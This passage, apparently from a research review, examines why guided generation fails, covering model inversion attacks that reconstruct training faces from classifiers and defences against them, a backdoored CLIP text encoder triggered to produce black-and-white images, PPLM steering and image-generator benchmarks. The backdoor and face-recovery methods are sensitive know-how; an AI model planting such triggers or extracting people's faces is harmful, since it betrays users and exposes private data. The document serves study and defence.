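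The information a network stores about its training pictures can differ from the features it uses to classify new ones, and both can differ from the features a person could recognise in a generated picture. A network trained on shuffled labels stores information but has no features that classify new photographs. With AT-AT, the network has both, but the search produces no recognisable likeness. A failed reconstruction may therefore mean only that the search found no recognisable features, even if the classifier has learned the class well.

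AT-AT also changes how we should read the 2019 argument. The BiDO classifier in the HSIC table was slightly less accurate than the AT-AT one (92.8% against 93.9%), but the attack accuracy against it was 78.0%. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much an actual search reveals. The theorem still holds for its ideal attacker, who knows even the imperceptible patterns in real pictures. A face generator is unlikely to reproduce those patterns accurately, and a person wouldn't see them if it did.

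### How far the causal claim goes

Because the assignment was random, the experiment is strong evidence that AT-AT's extra loss caused the drop in attack accuracy. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features were the reason, because the loss may also change the classifier in other ways.

One rival explanation is overconfidence. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that BiDO, NegLS and another defence make classifiers very confident about strangers' faces, so the search stops improving before it reaches the right person. Making the outputs less confident restored most, but not all, of the attack's success, so non-robust features may still contribute. The choice of search also matters, since Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, recovered many more faces from most defended classifiers by changing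 only the search.

If non-robust features were responsible, one might also expect reconstructions to get worse as classifiers become more fragile. Torp and colleagues trained AT-AT classifiers with five values of λ and measured how often each still gave the right answer after an extremely small adversarial change.

| λ | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy after a tiny adversarial change | Attack accuracy |
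|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 30.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.06 | 93.1% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.15 | 89.9% | 3.6% | 7.1% |

The ordinary classifier scored 96.0% after the same tiny change. Most of the effect had already appeared at λ = 0.01, and the most fragile classifier was not the hardest to invert. The effect may level off once a classifier relies heavily on non-robust features, but these five classifiers don't show a steady relationship.

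It is also unclear whether AT-AT removes recognisable features or only hides them from the search. Its left-hand loss still rewards any feature that helps on ordinary photographs, including the shape of a nose. The classifier might still respond to noses even if its gradient is dominated by imperceptible patterns, most of which the generator would filter out. One could test this by giving the classifier photographs with slight blur or random noise, which should disturb the fragile patterns but leave the face visible. If it still recognised most people, the generation would have failed because of the gradient, not because the classifier lacked recognisable features.

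The effect was smaller in some other settings:

- With 120 breeds of dog and ResNet-152, AT-AT reduced attack accuracy from 82.0% to 38.6%. Accuracy on new photographs fell from 86.7% to 81.4%.
- With ResNet-18 and CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, it reduced the attack accuracy of IF-GMI from 91.3% to only 78.3%. A different setting reduced it to 61.7%, but accuracy on new photographs fell from 85.9% to 78.7%.

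All three search methods in the study follow a classifier's gradient through StyleGAN-2. The results are good evidence about this kind of search, which the study applied mainly to face classifiers, but they don't establish that non-robust features cause failures in classifier-guided diffusion or in systems with text encoders.

### Text encoders altered on purpose

Researchers can deliberately alter what a text encoder does while keeping a working image generator unchanged. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied encoders with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger in the prompt. In their main experiment, they kept the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4 frozen and retrained its CLIP text encoder so that the trigger would produce a black-and-white picture.

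They then looked for side effects in prompts without the trigger. One group of 120 prompts asked for 20 subjects in black and white, using descriptions such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". A control group of 120 used neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". For each prompt, they made pictures with the original and altered encoders from the same starting noise. An unaltered CLIP model scored how well each picture matched its prompt. Any systematic difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the change to the encoder.

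The damaged prompts were those related to the target style. For example, "A black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture. The worst scores in this group fell by about a third, while unrelated control prompts scored about the same as before. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Chen and Zhu also measured how far each prompt's embedding had moved:

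drift = 1 − cos(original embedding, altered embedding)

On average, black-and-white prompts drifted 9.4 times as far as the controls. The ratio was 3.2 when the backdoor's target was a blurry style instead, and 1.5 when it was a dog. The pictures for dog-related prompts showed no significant overall decline compared with the controls (p = 0.83). An altered encoder therefore doesn't always produce a detectable failure, even for prompts close to the altered concept.

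Changing the encoder's weights seems to have caused the damage. Chen and Zhu also tested a backdoor that adds one learned word vector and leaves the rest of the encoder frozen. With that method, scores for both black-and-white prompts and controls stayed close to their original values.

The encoder represented the black-and-white style well enough before the retraining, although someone who saw only the colour picture of the cat might conclude that it had never learned what "black and white" means. We can trace the failure to the encoder without knowing whether the concept is gone, because the altered encoder may still distinguish black and white from colour in a form that the frozen generator can't use. Chen and Zhu plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that previously separate groups of styles now overlapped, so the encoder may have lost some of the distinction. But two dimensions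 can hide differences that exist in the full embedding. A probe trained to tell black-and-white prompts from colour ones would be a better test.

Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss damage like this. Previous work on the same kind of backdoor reported only a small drop in the average CLIP score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. General collections of captions rarely include requests for black-and-white pictures, so the prompts that fail have little effect on the average. Finding a gap in an encoder requires testing many prompts close to the suspected concept.

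### Planting a shortcut in a classifier

Experimenters can also plant a known spurious feature in a classifier and see whether guided pictures reveal it. A defence called Trap-MID comes close to this. Torp and colleagues describe the defender as training a face classifier to give a particular label whenever a picture contains a trigger pattern. The pattern is meant to raise the score more easily than a likeness of the person does, so that a search for high-scoring pictures finds the pattern instead of the face.

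In Torp and colleagues' tests with ResNet-152 and FaceScrub, Trap-MID reduced attack accuracy from 88.2% to 40.1%. The classifier still recognised 92.6% of new photographs, so it had learned the faces. The drop is consistent with the search often settling on the planted pattern. But attack accuracy measures only whether the face is right, so it can't show that the pattern was in the pictures.

AT-AT also plants features by pairing imperceptible patterns with labels. Its reconstructions mostly fail to resemble the right person, but a viewer can't tell from them which patterns the classifier learned. Nguyen and colleagues planted visible changes, such as rearranged quarters, which were much easier to find in the guided pictures.

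A more direct test would add a small visible mark, such as a yellow sticker, to a known share of one class's training photographs. The experimenter would first run the classifier on real photographs with and without the sticker to confirm that it relies on the mark, and check that the generator can draw one. Counting stickers in the guided pictures would show how often guidance exposes a feature that the classifier is known to use. Repeating the test with fainter stickers could show how visible a feature has to be for guidance to expose it.

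## Keeping both networks and changing the search or the judge

If two networks fail to produce something under one search but succeed under another, the guiding model had enough information and the generator was able to produce the result. This doesn't follow if the new search adds information of its own, as SeedSelect does when it moves the starting noise towards real photographs.

In a diffusion model, the easiest change is to draw new starting noise. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3 can produce visibly better or worse pictures for the same prompt depending on the noise alone. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some noise patterns produce pictures that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others do not under strong guidance. A few failures from one or two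 noise patterns are therefore weak evidence about either network.

Model inversion and steered text provide more detailed evidence, because researchers there have kept the trained networks fixed and compared several searches.

### Searches that stop too early

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues measured the overconfidence that some defences against model inversion cause. They showed face classifiers photographs of strangers and recorded the probability each classifier gave its top answer. They also ran PPA, a standard inversion search, on the same classifiers.

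| Training | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE (erases random parts of the training photographs) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| NegLS | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| BiDO+ (BiDO with extra training on strangers) | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| TL-DMI | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of photographs and their labels) | 0.27 | 10.9% |

BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS were also each trained in eight versions, with different settings but similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. Within each group, the versions that were more confident about people they weren't trained to recognise tended to be harder to invert, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

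The search starts from random faces that the classifier was not trained on. An ordinary classifier gives the target's name a high score only when the face is close to the target's, so the likeness improves as the score rises. With the overconfident classifiers, the score nearly reached its maximum while the face was still far from any real photograph of the target. The gradient then shrank, and the search made little further progress.

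To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues divided a classifier's raw outputs o by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(o_y / T) / Σₖ exp(oₖ / T)

Dividing all of a classifier's outputs by the same number, T, keeps them in the same order, so its top answer for each picture doesn't change. A larger T makes the probabilities less extreme. As T rose from 4 to 35 for a defended classifier, average confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Making an ordinary classifier's probabilities more extreme raised its confidence on strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. Anyone who has the classifier can rescale its outputs without retraining it, so this is a change to the search. Even before rescaling, the defended classifier contained enough information about most of the faces.

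It is less clear which part of the search benefits. If a search follows the gradient of log p(y | x), its push on the target's output is

(1 − p(y | x)) / T

which almost disappears once the probability is close to 1. But PPA follows a loss computed from normalised outputs. It uses the probabilities to pick promising random faces at the start and the best reconstructions at the end. If the normalisation removes the overall size of the outputs, dividing them by T doesn't affect the gradient steps at all. The improvement would then have to come from better choices at the start and end, because it is hard to rank candidates whose probabilities are all close to 1. Testing each stage with and without rescaling would settle this.

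Overconfidence also explains only part of the resistance. The rescaled classifier was slightly less confident about strangers than the ordinary one, but attack accuracy stayed six points lower. BiDO+ removed BiDO's overconfidence but was almost as hard to invert. TL-DMI was only slightly more confident than the ordinary classifier, and Mixup was less confident, yet both resisted the search well. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection (86.3%), so Mixup's effect seems to depend on the blending. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining resistance may come from a reliance on non-robust features, which Torp and colleagues had proposed as the cause of such failures.

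### Recovering more faces from the same networks

Smith and colleagues studied classifiers trained in 13 ways. They kept each classifier and the face generator fixed, and changed the quantity that PPA optimises and the size of its steps. For some of their ResNet-152 classifiers, the table compares the result from standard PPA with the best result among standard PPA and two modified versions.

| Training | FaceScrub: standard | FaceScrub: best of three | CelebA: standard | CelebA: best of three |
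|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The best of three searches can't score below the standard one, so small gains are weak evidence of improvement. The gain for NegLS on FaceScrub is far too large to be explained this way. The FaceNet distance to the nearest real photograph also fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as standard PPA achieves with an ordinary classifier (0.806). Most of the original failure therefore came from the search. On CelebA, the same changes hardly helped with NegLS. That classifier may contain less information about its faces, or it may need a different search.

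NegLS's developers had tested it against similar changes, but one at a time. Smith and colleagues found the weakness by combining them. A defence that withstands several reasonable searches can still fail against another.

No single search worked best for every classifier. Smith and colleagues also modified IF-GMI, the newer search method. Modifying it raised attack accuracy against NegLS from 8.7% to 53.2%. Against the ordinary classifier, however, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8% with one modification and to 78.1% with the other. Using the modified search on every classifier would have missed some faces that the standard search recovered.

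The gradients along a failed search were not a reliable guide either. For NegLS, they traced the eyes, nose and mouth even when standard PPA failed. For Trap-MID, they were sparse and much less face-like, but the modified searches still recovered most of the faces. The alignment score of Peng and colleagues, which measures how much of the gradient the generator can follow, predicted attack accuracy poorly for classifiers outside the group used to fit the prediction.

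AT-AT is the clearest exception, since none of the three searches made much progress with it on either set of faces. Its failed reconstructions are therefore less likely to be due to poor tuning, although a very different search might still succeed.

The Mixup results should make us cautious about the strong protection that Zhang and colleagues reported. Smith and colleagues used a milder form of blending, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but changing the search raised attack accuracy on their version to 90.6%. Running the modified searches on the more heavily blended classifier would show whether it really hides the faces or only resists standard PPA.

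### The same pictures under different judges

All these attack accuracies depend on a judge, usually a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people. Smith and colleagues scored the same pictures from standard PPA with two judges of identical design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. On real FaceScrub photographs, the judges were 96.9% and 93.3% accurate, respectively.

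| Classifier that guided the search | Ordinary judge | Robust judge | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Robust, mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Robust, strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% | 1.217 |

The choice of judge reverses the result. The ordinary classifier led to the right face about twice as often as the most robust one by the ordinary judge's scores, but about half as often by the robust judge's. Each judge gave higher scores to pictures from classifiers trained similarly to it, perhaps because the judge and those classifiers use similar features. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct. FaceNet, a third network, put the pictures from the ordinary and most robust classifiers at similar distances from the real photographs, which doesn't support a twofold difference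 in either direction.

Some results don't depend on this choice. Standard PPA did badly with NegLS when measured by either judge or by FaceNet. On CelebA, the ordinary classifier's score hardly depended on the judge (45.9% and 51.8%), but the most robust classifier's score rose from 26.6% to 73.4% when the judge changed.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, used a very different judge, Gemini 2.0, which is a general-purpose model that accepts pictures and text. They gave it one reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person as the photographs. With real photographs in place of the reconstruction, Gemini correctly classified 93.8% of matching pairs and 95.6% of mismatched ones.

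In one test of PPA on a ResNet-18 classifier, the usual judge accepted 91.4% of the reconstructions, and Gemini accepted 28.4% as likenesses. The usual judge accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted, but also 90.1% of those Gemini rejected. The usual judge's approval was therefore almost no evidence that Gemini would accept a reconstruction, because it raised the probability only from 28.4% to 29.4%.

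Ho and colleagues argue that many of the disputed pictures contain adversarial features that fool both the guiding classifier and a judge trained for the same task. As a control, they assigned random FaceScrub names to photographs of unrelated people. The usual judge's prediction matched the assigned name for only 0.9% of these photographs, compared with 89.0% of the rejected reconstructions.

This control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the usual judge picks the assigned person because of a partial likeness. The judge has to choose one name from a fixed list, and a rejected reconstruction may have the right hair, jaw and eyebrows without being a convincing match. A random stranger usually looks nothing like the assigned person, so photographs of lookalikes would be a fairer control.

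Gemini may also reject pictures for reasons unrelated to identity. When the search used a generator trained on faces from works of art, Gemini accepted 1.6% of the results and the usual judge accepted 72.5%. Some of the pictures Gemini rejected might have had the right features but looked too much like paintings. The judges' acceptance rates were much closer for dog breeds (74.6% and 82.0%), where the picture only has to show the right kind of dog.

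The judge therefore needs to be tested on generated pictures, because good results on photographs don't carry over to them. People could compare each reconstruction with photographs of the target and several lookalikes, without knowing which person is the target.

### Does robustness still predict reconstruction?

Torp and colleagues' formula predicts attack accuracy from a classifier's robustness, but they didn't expect it to hold for defences that disrupt the search's gradients. Smith and colleagues suspected that the search and the judge caused some of these exceptions. They fitted the same kind of formula to 16 classifiers, then used it to predict attack accuracy for 32 others trained in different ways. The table gives the fit on those 32 as a pseudo-R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

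| Search | Ordinary judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Best of three | 0.655 | 0.740 |

With both changes, the typical prediction error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points. The link between robustness and reconstruction is therefore broader than the original study suggested, and some defences had seemed to be exceptions only because one search failed on them.

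Changing the judge improved the fit more than changing the search did. This result calls for caution because a robust judge may give higher scores to pictures made with robust classifiers even when the likeness is no better, which would by itself strengthen the correlation. Human ratings or FaceNet distances would be a more neutral test.

Trap-MID also shows that fragility doesn't prevent reconstruction. Its FaceScrub classifier got every photograph wrong after an adversarial change too small to see, while the ordinary classifier still got 85.3% right. Yet the modified searches reached 87.3% attack accuracy against the Trap-MID classifier. The link between fragility and failed guidance is a tendency across many classifiers, so we can't infer from one classifier's fragility that its guidance will fail.

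### Steering text with a classifier

An early text system shows how much the search matters when both models stay the same. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers the language model GPT-2 with a small classifier or a list of words. In the product formula, GPT-2 supplies the generator prior p(x) and the classifier supplies p(a | x) for a wanted attribute a, such as positive sentiment.

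GPT-2 writes one token at a time and keeps a numerical record H of the text so far. Before each new token, PPLM adjusts this record by adding ΔH, which it updates three to ten times:

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α sets the step size and γ controls how strongly the gradient's length is evened out.

Without further constraints, this soon produces unnatural text that scores highly with the classifier, much like the unreadable "digits" that evolved images produced. PPLM therefore penalises large changes to GPT-2's predictions for the next token. It also draws each token from a weighted mixture of the altered probabilities p̃ and the original ones p, proportional to

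p̃^β · p^(1−β)

with β usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

Dathathri and colleagues compared four ways of using the same GPT-2 and guiding models. Human raters judged whether the text had the requested topic or sentiment.

| Search | Right topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| One unguided text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Best-scoring of several unguided texts | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| One guided text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
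| Best-scoring of several guided texts | 51.7% | 73.7% |

The guided texts show that GPT-2 can write about the requested topics and that the word lists capture them. Someone who had only picked the best of several unguided texts might have doubted one or the other. Picking the best text works only if a suitable one is among the candidates. Dathathri and colleagues suggest that it helped more with sentiment than with topics because unguided GPT-2 already writes negative sentences fairly often.

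However, success doesn't show that the guiding model understood the topic. For topics, the guiding model was only a list of words, and it rewarded GPT-2 for making those words more likely. Related words that weren't on the list also became more common, and GPT-2 must have supplied those associations.

### Codes that satisfy the classifiers but not the generator

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a system in which the request is a short code with a separate part for each attribute. During training, an encoder turns a restaurant review into a code, and a small classifier reads one attribute from each part. An injector then uses the code to adjust the layers of a language model, which learns to reproduce the review.

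To write a new review, the system needs a code for the requested attributes without having a review to encode. One option is to search for a code z that satisfies the classifiers:

z* = arg min over z of Σₐ CE(Wₐ zₐ, cₐ)

CE is the cross-entropy, zₐ is the part of the code for attribute a, Wₐ is the classifier applied to it, and cₐ is the requested value. Another option is to train a small network on real reviews to predict their codes from their labels. Because it minimises squared error, this network learns roughly the average code for each combination of labels.

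The reviews have four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. In the test, cuisine has five possible values and the others have two each, so random guessing is right 42.5% of the time on average. A separate set of classifiers judged the text.

| Language model | Optimised code, familiar combinations | Predicted code, one new combination | Optimised code, many new combinations | Predicted code, many new combinations |
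|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 43.0% | 55.2% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 46.9% | 61.5% | Not reported | 59.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 45.3% | 64.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 41.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% | 69.5% |

The two left-hand columns of results cover different combinations, so comparing them is unfair. The two right-hand columns cover the same 20 of the 40 possible combinations and show a smaller but consistent advantage for predicted codes. The advantage is larger on familiar combinations, where predicted codes reach 67.7% for GPT-2 and 81.7% for LLaMA.

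The classifiers accepted the optimised codes, so the search had met its objective. But that objective doesn't keep the code similar to those of real reviews. Once a code gives the right answer, scaling it up usually lowers the cross-entropy further, so the search tends to keep enlarging it.

Bing and Shao measured how far each code was from the centre of the real codes, relative to their usual spread. The distance was about 1.0 for a real review's code, 0.5 to 0.6 for predicted codes, and 3.3 for GPT-2 and 3.7 for LLaMA for optimised codes. Optimised codes were also about four times as far from their ten nearest training codes as a real review's code was.

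The injector had never received such off-manifold codes in training. In LLaMA, an optimised code changed the layers' values about 40 times as much as a real code did, and the effect grew from layer to layer. The resulting text often repeated the same words in a loop or was unrelated to restaurants.

More searching didn't help. Bing and Shao tried nine combinations of step size and number of steps with GPT-2 and three with LLaMA, using up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy never exceeded 47%. Adding a penalty for unusual codes did help:

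CE(Wₐ zₐ, cₐ) + β · average of ((zₐ − μₐ) / σₐ)²

Here μₐ and σₐ are the mean and spread of the real codes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy on familiar combinations from 43.8% to 57.4% with GPT-2 and from 41.7% to 52.8% with LLaMA. Because it pulls every code towards the mean, they also tried a version that has no effect within two standard deviations of the mean. That version still raised accuracy by more than eight points with both models, which suggests that keeping codes within the normal range helps by itself.

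The fault therefore lay mainly in the requested code, because a better code improved the text with the same encoder, classifiers, injector and language model. The classifiers did accept meaningless codes, but they had learned only from codes of real reviews. Within that range, they had helped organise the codes well enough for the predicted ones to work.

Even with the best penalty, optimised codes did much worse than predicted ones. Averaging seems to explain much of the difference. A single review's code reflects its wording as well as its labels, and codes for reviews with the same combination of labels varied more than the average codes for different combinations did. With GPT-2, the code of one real review with the right labels gave 61.5% accuracy, while the average of 256 such codes gave 68.1%, about the same as a predicted code.

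PPLM also scored at chance on this benchmark, at 42.5% when steering GPT-2 Medium. Its safeguards keep the next-token probabilities close to GPT-2's, but evidently that isn't enough to control four attributes at once.

### When nonsense passes the test

The unfair comparison in the table was meant to avoid a misleading judge. In the test with one new combination, the request was for a negative review of an American restaurant, written by a man in the present tense. LLaMA's text from optimised codes was nonsense but scored 64.2% on average over five training runs. The judge tended to label nonsense "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to match three of the four requested attributes. The same models scored 41.3% on the 39 familiar combinations.

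Bing and Shao consider the test with many new combinations free of this problem, but their figures suggest that some of it remains. For the same three models, optimised codes scored 48.5% to 52.8% on the new half of the combinations but only 34.5% to 40.1% on the familiar half. It would be strange for a method to control new combinations better than familiar ones. Averaged over the two halves, the models scored between 42.6% and 44.3%, close to chance, as one would expect if the judge's usual answers fit the new half better. The real advantage of predicted codes may therefore be larger than the table shows.

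A simpler test, with sentiment as the only attribute, is harder to interpret. Text from optimised codes scored 50.0%, exactly chance, with one judge and 91.6% with another. The second judge was right for 83% of the negative requests and all the positive ones. Bing and Shao dismiss its higher score as a tendency to answer "positive" on garbled text, but a judge that always did so would have got every negative request wrong. The text was garbled, but it apparently still contained some trace of the requested sentiment that only one judge could detect.

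## Failures of released image generators

Most people who notice a failure in an image generator can change only the prompt, not the text encoder or the embeddings, and they often don't know what parts a commercial product contains. They can still repeat a prompt, compare the results with those from a slightly different one, and try both on other products. How much these tests reveal depends largely on what the developers have published.

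### DALL-E 2 and CLIP's image embedding

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of DALL-E 2. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe a system with two stages. A network called the prior turns a caption y into z, a CLIP embedding of a picture that would fit the caption. A diffusion model called the decoder then draws the picture x:

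p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) · p(z | y)

The decoder can also generate images from the embedding of an existing picture. The researchers encoded a picture and decoded its embedding several times with different random noise. They inferred that CLIP had kept the information that stayed the same across the results and lost whatever varied.

"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents" describes a decoder that generates images from CLIP image embeddings. One test used a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a label that read "iPod". As a classifier, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet from the embedding of the same photograph, the decoder mostly drew apples and never drew an iPod. The embedding apparently still represented the apple, even though CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod when it compared the embedding with the class names.

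The decoder's starting noise slightly weakens this conclusion. The researchers had worked backwards from the photograph to find that noise, then added fresh noise during decoding. Some of the apple's shape could have come from the starting noise, much as SeedSelect's noise can carry the shape of a reference picture. Decoding the same embedding from random noise would show whether it did.

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues suggested that CLIP's embedding doesn't explicitly tie colours to objects. As evidence, they decoded the embeddings of existing pictures and found that the resulting images often swapped the colours of two objects. This test didn't use the prior, so the fault had to be in the embedding or the decoder. However, Koishigarina and colleagues later used probes to recover object colours from CLIP's image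 embeddings quite reliably, at least for plain shapes. The decoder may therefore have failed to use information that the embedding contained.

Ramesh and colleagues showed garbled signs that were supposed to say "deep learning" and suggested two causes: the embedding may not record spelling precisely, and the tokens hide a word's letters from the model. This was also a conjecture they didn't test, but Liu and colleagues later confirmed the second cause for generators that use T5. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the lack of fine detail in complex scenes on the decoder, which drew at only 64 by 64 pixels before other networks enlarged the picture.

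### Failures that several generators share

Outsiders can also look for failures that several products share. If the products use the same encoder with different generators and all fail on the same prompts, the encoder may well be the cause. For example, if the encoder barely separates "a sky with clouds" from "a sky without clouds", every generator that relies on it is likely to get one of the two wrong.

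Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built a search for such pairs, called MultiMon. It compares every caption in a collection with every other one and looks for pairs with

- the highest possible similarity according to CLIP
- a similarity below 0.7 according to DistilRoBERTa, a separate text encoder

Such a pair probably differs in meaning in a way that CLIP barely encodes. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and prompted it to list the kinds of difference that CLIP missed. GPT-4 listed 14 kinds from two collections of captions, then wrote 82 new pairs for each. The researchers counted how many of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

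| Difference between the two sentences | New pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|
| Negation | 100% |
| "Few" or "many" | 98.7% |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | 89.6% |
| Numbers | 72.0% |
| Attributes such as colour or size | 35.3% |
| Words with two meanings | 1.2% |

The last row shows that GPT-4's proposals needed checking, since CLIP separated nearly all of the new pairs of that kind.

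To test whether the pairs caused wrong pictures, Tong and colleagues ran both prompts from 100 of them through one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, or Midjourney 5.1). Two of the researchers judged which prompt, if either, each picture matched, without knowing where the pair had come from. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, against 20.5% in a comparison group for which GPT-4 had looked for patterns in random pairs of captions.

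About 9% of the MultiMon pairs described scenes that would look the same, but these can explain at most nine of the 80 percentage points. The easier prompts in the comparison group are a bigger problem. One comparison pair contrasted a woman painting a landscape with a landscape painting on a wall. Negation and exact numbers might be hard for an image generator regardless of its encoder, so a better comparison would use pairs about negation and number that CLIP separates well.

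The information may still be present when the similarity is above 0.88. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could in principle use a small difference between two embeddings.

### Shared encoder or shared data?

Generators that share an encoder may also share training pictures and captions. Marioriyad and colleagues list the components of several generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2 and XL. All three learned from LAION-5B, but each uses a different version of CLIP. So when models in this family fail on the same prompts, their training data is more alike than their encoders are.

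The training data could well be responsible. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of failures with negation, counting and spatial relations, reports that only about 0.6% of captions in LAION-400M and about 0.4% in COCO contain explicit negation. Fewer than 2% of training examples show more than five of the object to be counted, and fewer than 5% involve complicated spatial arrangements. A generator trained on few captions containing "without" has little chance to learn what to leave out, even if the encoder represents the word perfectly. But encoders such as CLIP also learn from web captions, so the rarity of negation could equally explain a fault in the encoder.

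Tong and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving 27 of their prompts to generators that they believed did not use CLIP. DeepFloyd, which uses T5, failed on 70.8% of them and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%. CLIP therefore can't be the only cause. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 80%, because the 27 prompts came from figures in the paper that illustrated failures. The DALL-E 3 result is also hard to interpret because Tong and colleagues describe its encoder as proprietary, while Marioriyad and colleagues list it as based on CLIP.

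Failures that generators do not share are more informative here. When Tong and colleagues repeated their search with T5 in place of CLIP, they found two weaknesses they had not seen in CLIP: confusion between pronouns such as "he" and "they", and confusion between times of day. In the examples they show, DeepFloyd drew these prompts incorrectly and Stable Diffusion XL drew them correctly. They had predicted these failures from T5's embeddings alone, before generating any images, which makes the encoder a more likely cause than if they had found the difference by chance. However, there are only a few examples, and the two systems also have different generators.

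### Negation, counting and space in 2026

Vatsa and colleagues give two reasons for the failures besides rare captions. Attention works with continuous weights and has no step at which a model counts objects or excludes one, and the usual scores favor plausible-looking pictures even when those pictures don't follow the instructions. They conclude that larger models of the same kind won't solve the problem.

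Since then, the simpler failures have become much less common. On GenEval, whose prompts are fairly simple, the top score was 0.61 in 2023. Recent models reach about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). Some of the remaining errors on GenEval are mistakes by its automatic judge. *EPIC* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that the judge had marked as wrong and found that 190 of them met the requirements.

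Image generators still fail often on harder prompts. Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts that they expected the best generators to struggle with, such as one asking for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which a picture meets every requirement.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Hidden calculation | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
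| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 | 40.5 |

The researchers chose difficult prompts, so these scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday ones. The scores did improve steadily across OpenAI's releases, which is unexpected given the pessimism about scale in the survey, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the improvement came from scale.

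The rewritten prompts are the most useful result for attribution, because the image model stayed the same. Rewriting raised its score from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts that depend on a hidden calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably work out a suitable number for each die and put it in the prompt. GPT-Image-2.5 could evidently draw many of these pictures once another model had done the arithmetic, so the problem was in the original request. Rewriting did not help with spatial prompts, where the strict score fell and a more lenient score stayed about the same. Either the image model has trouble drawing such scenes, or words are a poor way to specify them.

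GPT-6 Astra's result bears on the survey's argument about attention. Language models also rely on attention, yet GPT-6 Astra did much better on quantities when it could write a program to place the objects. Attention evidently doesn't prevent a model from handling an exact number. The program does include the explicit counting step that the survey says image generators lack, so that part of the argument may be right.

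#### Counting

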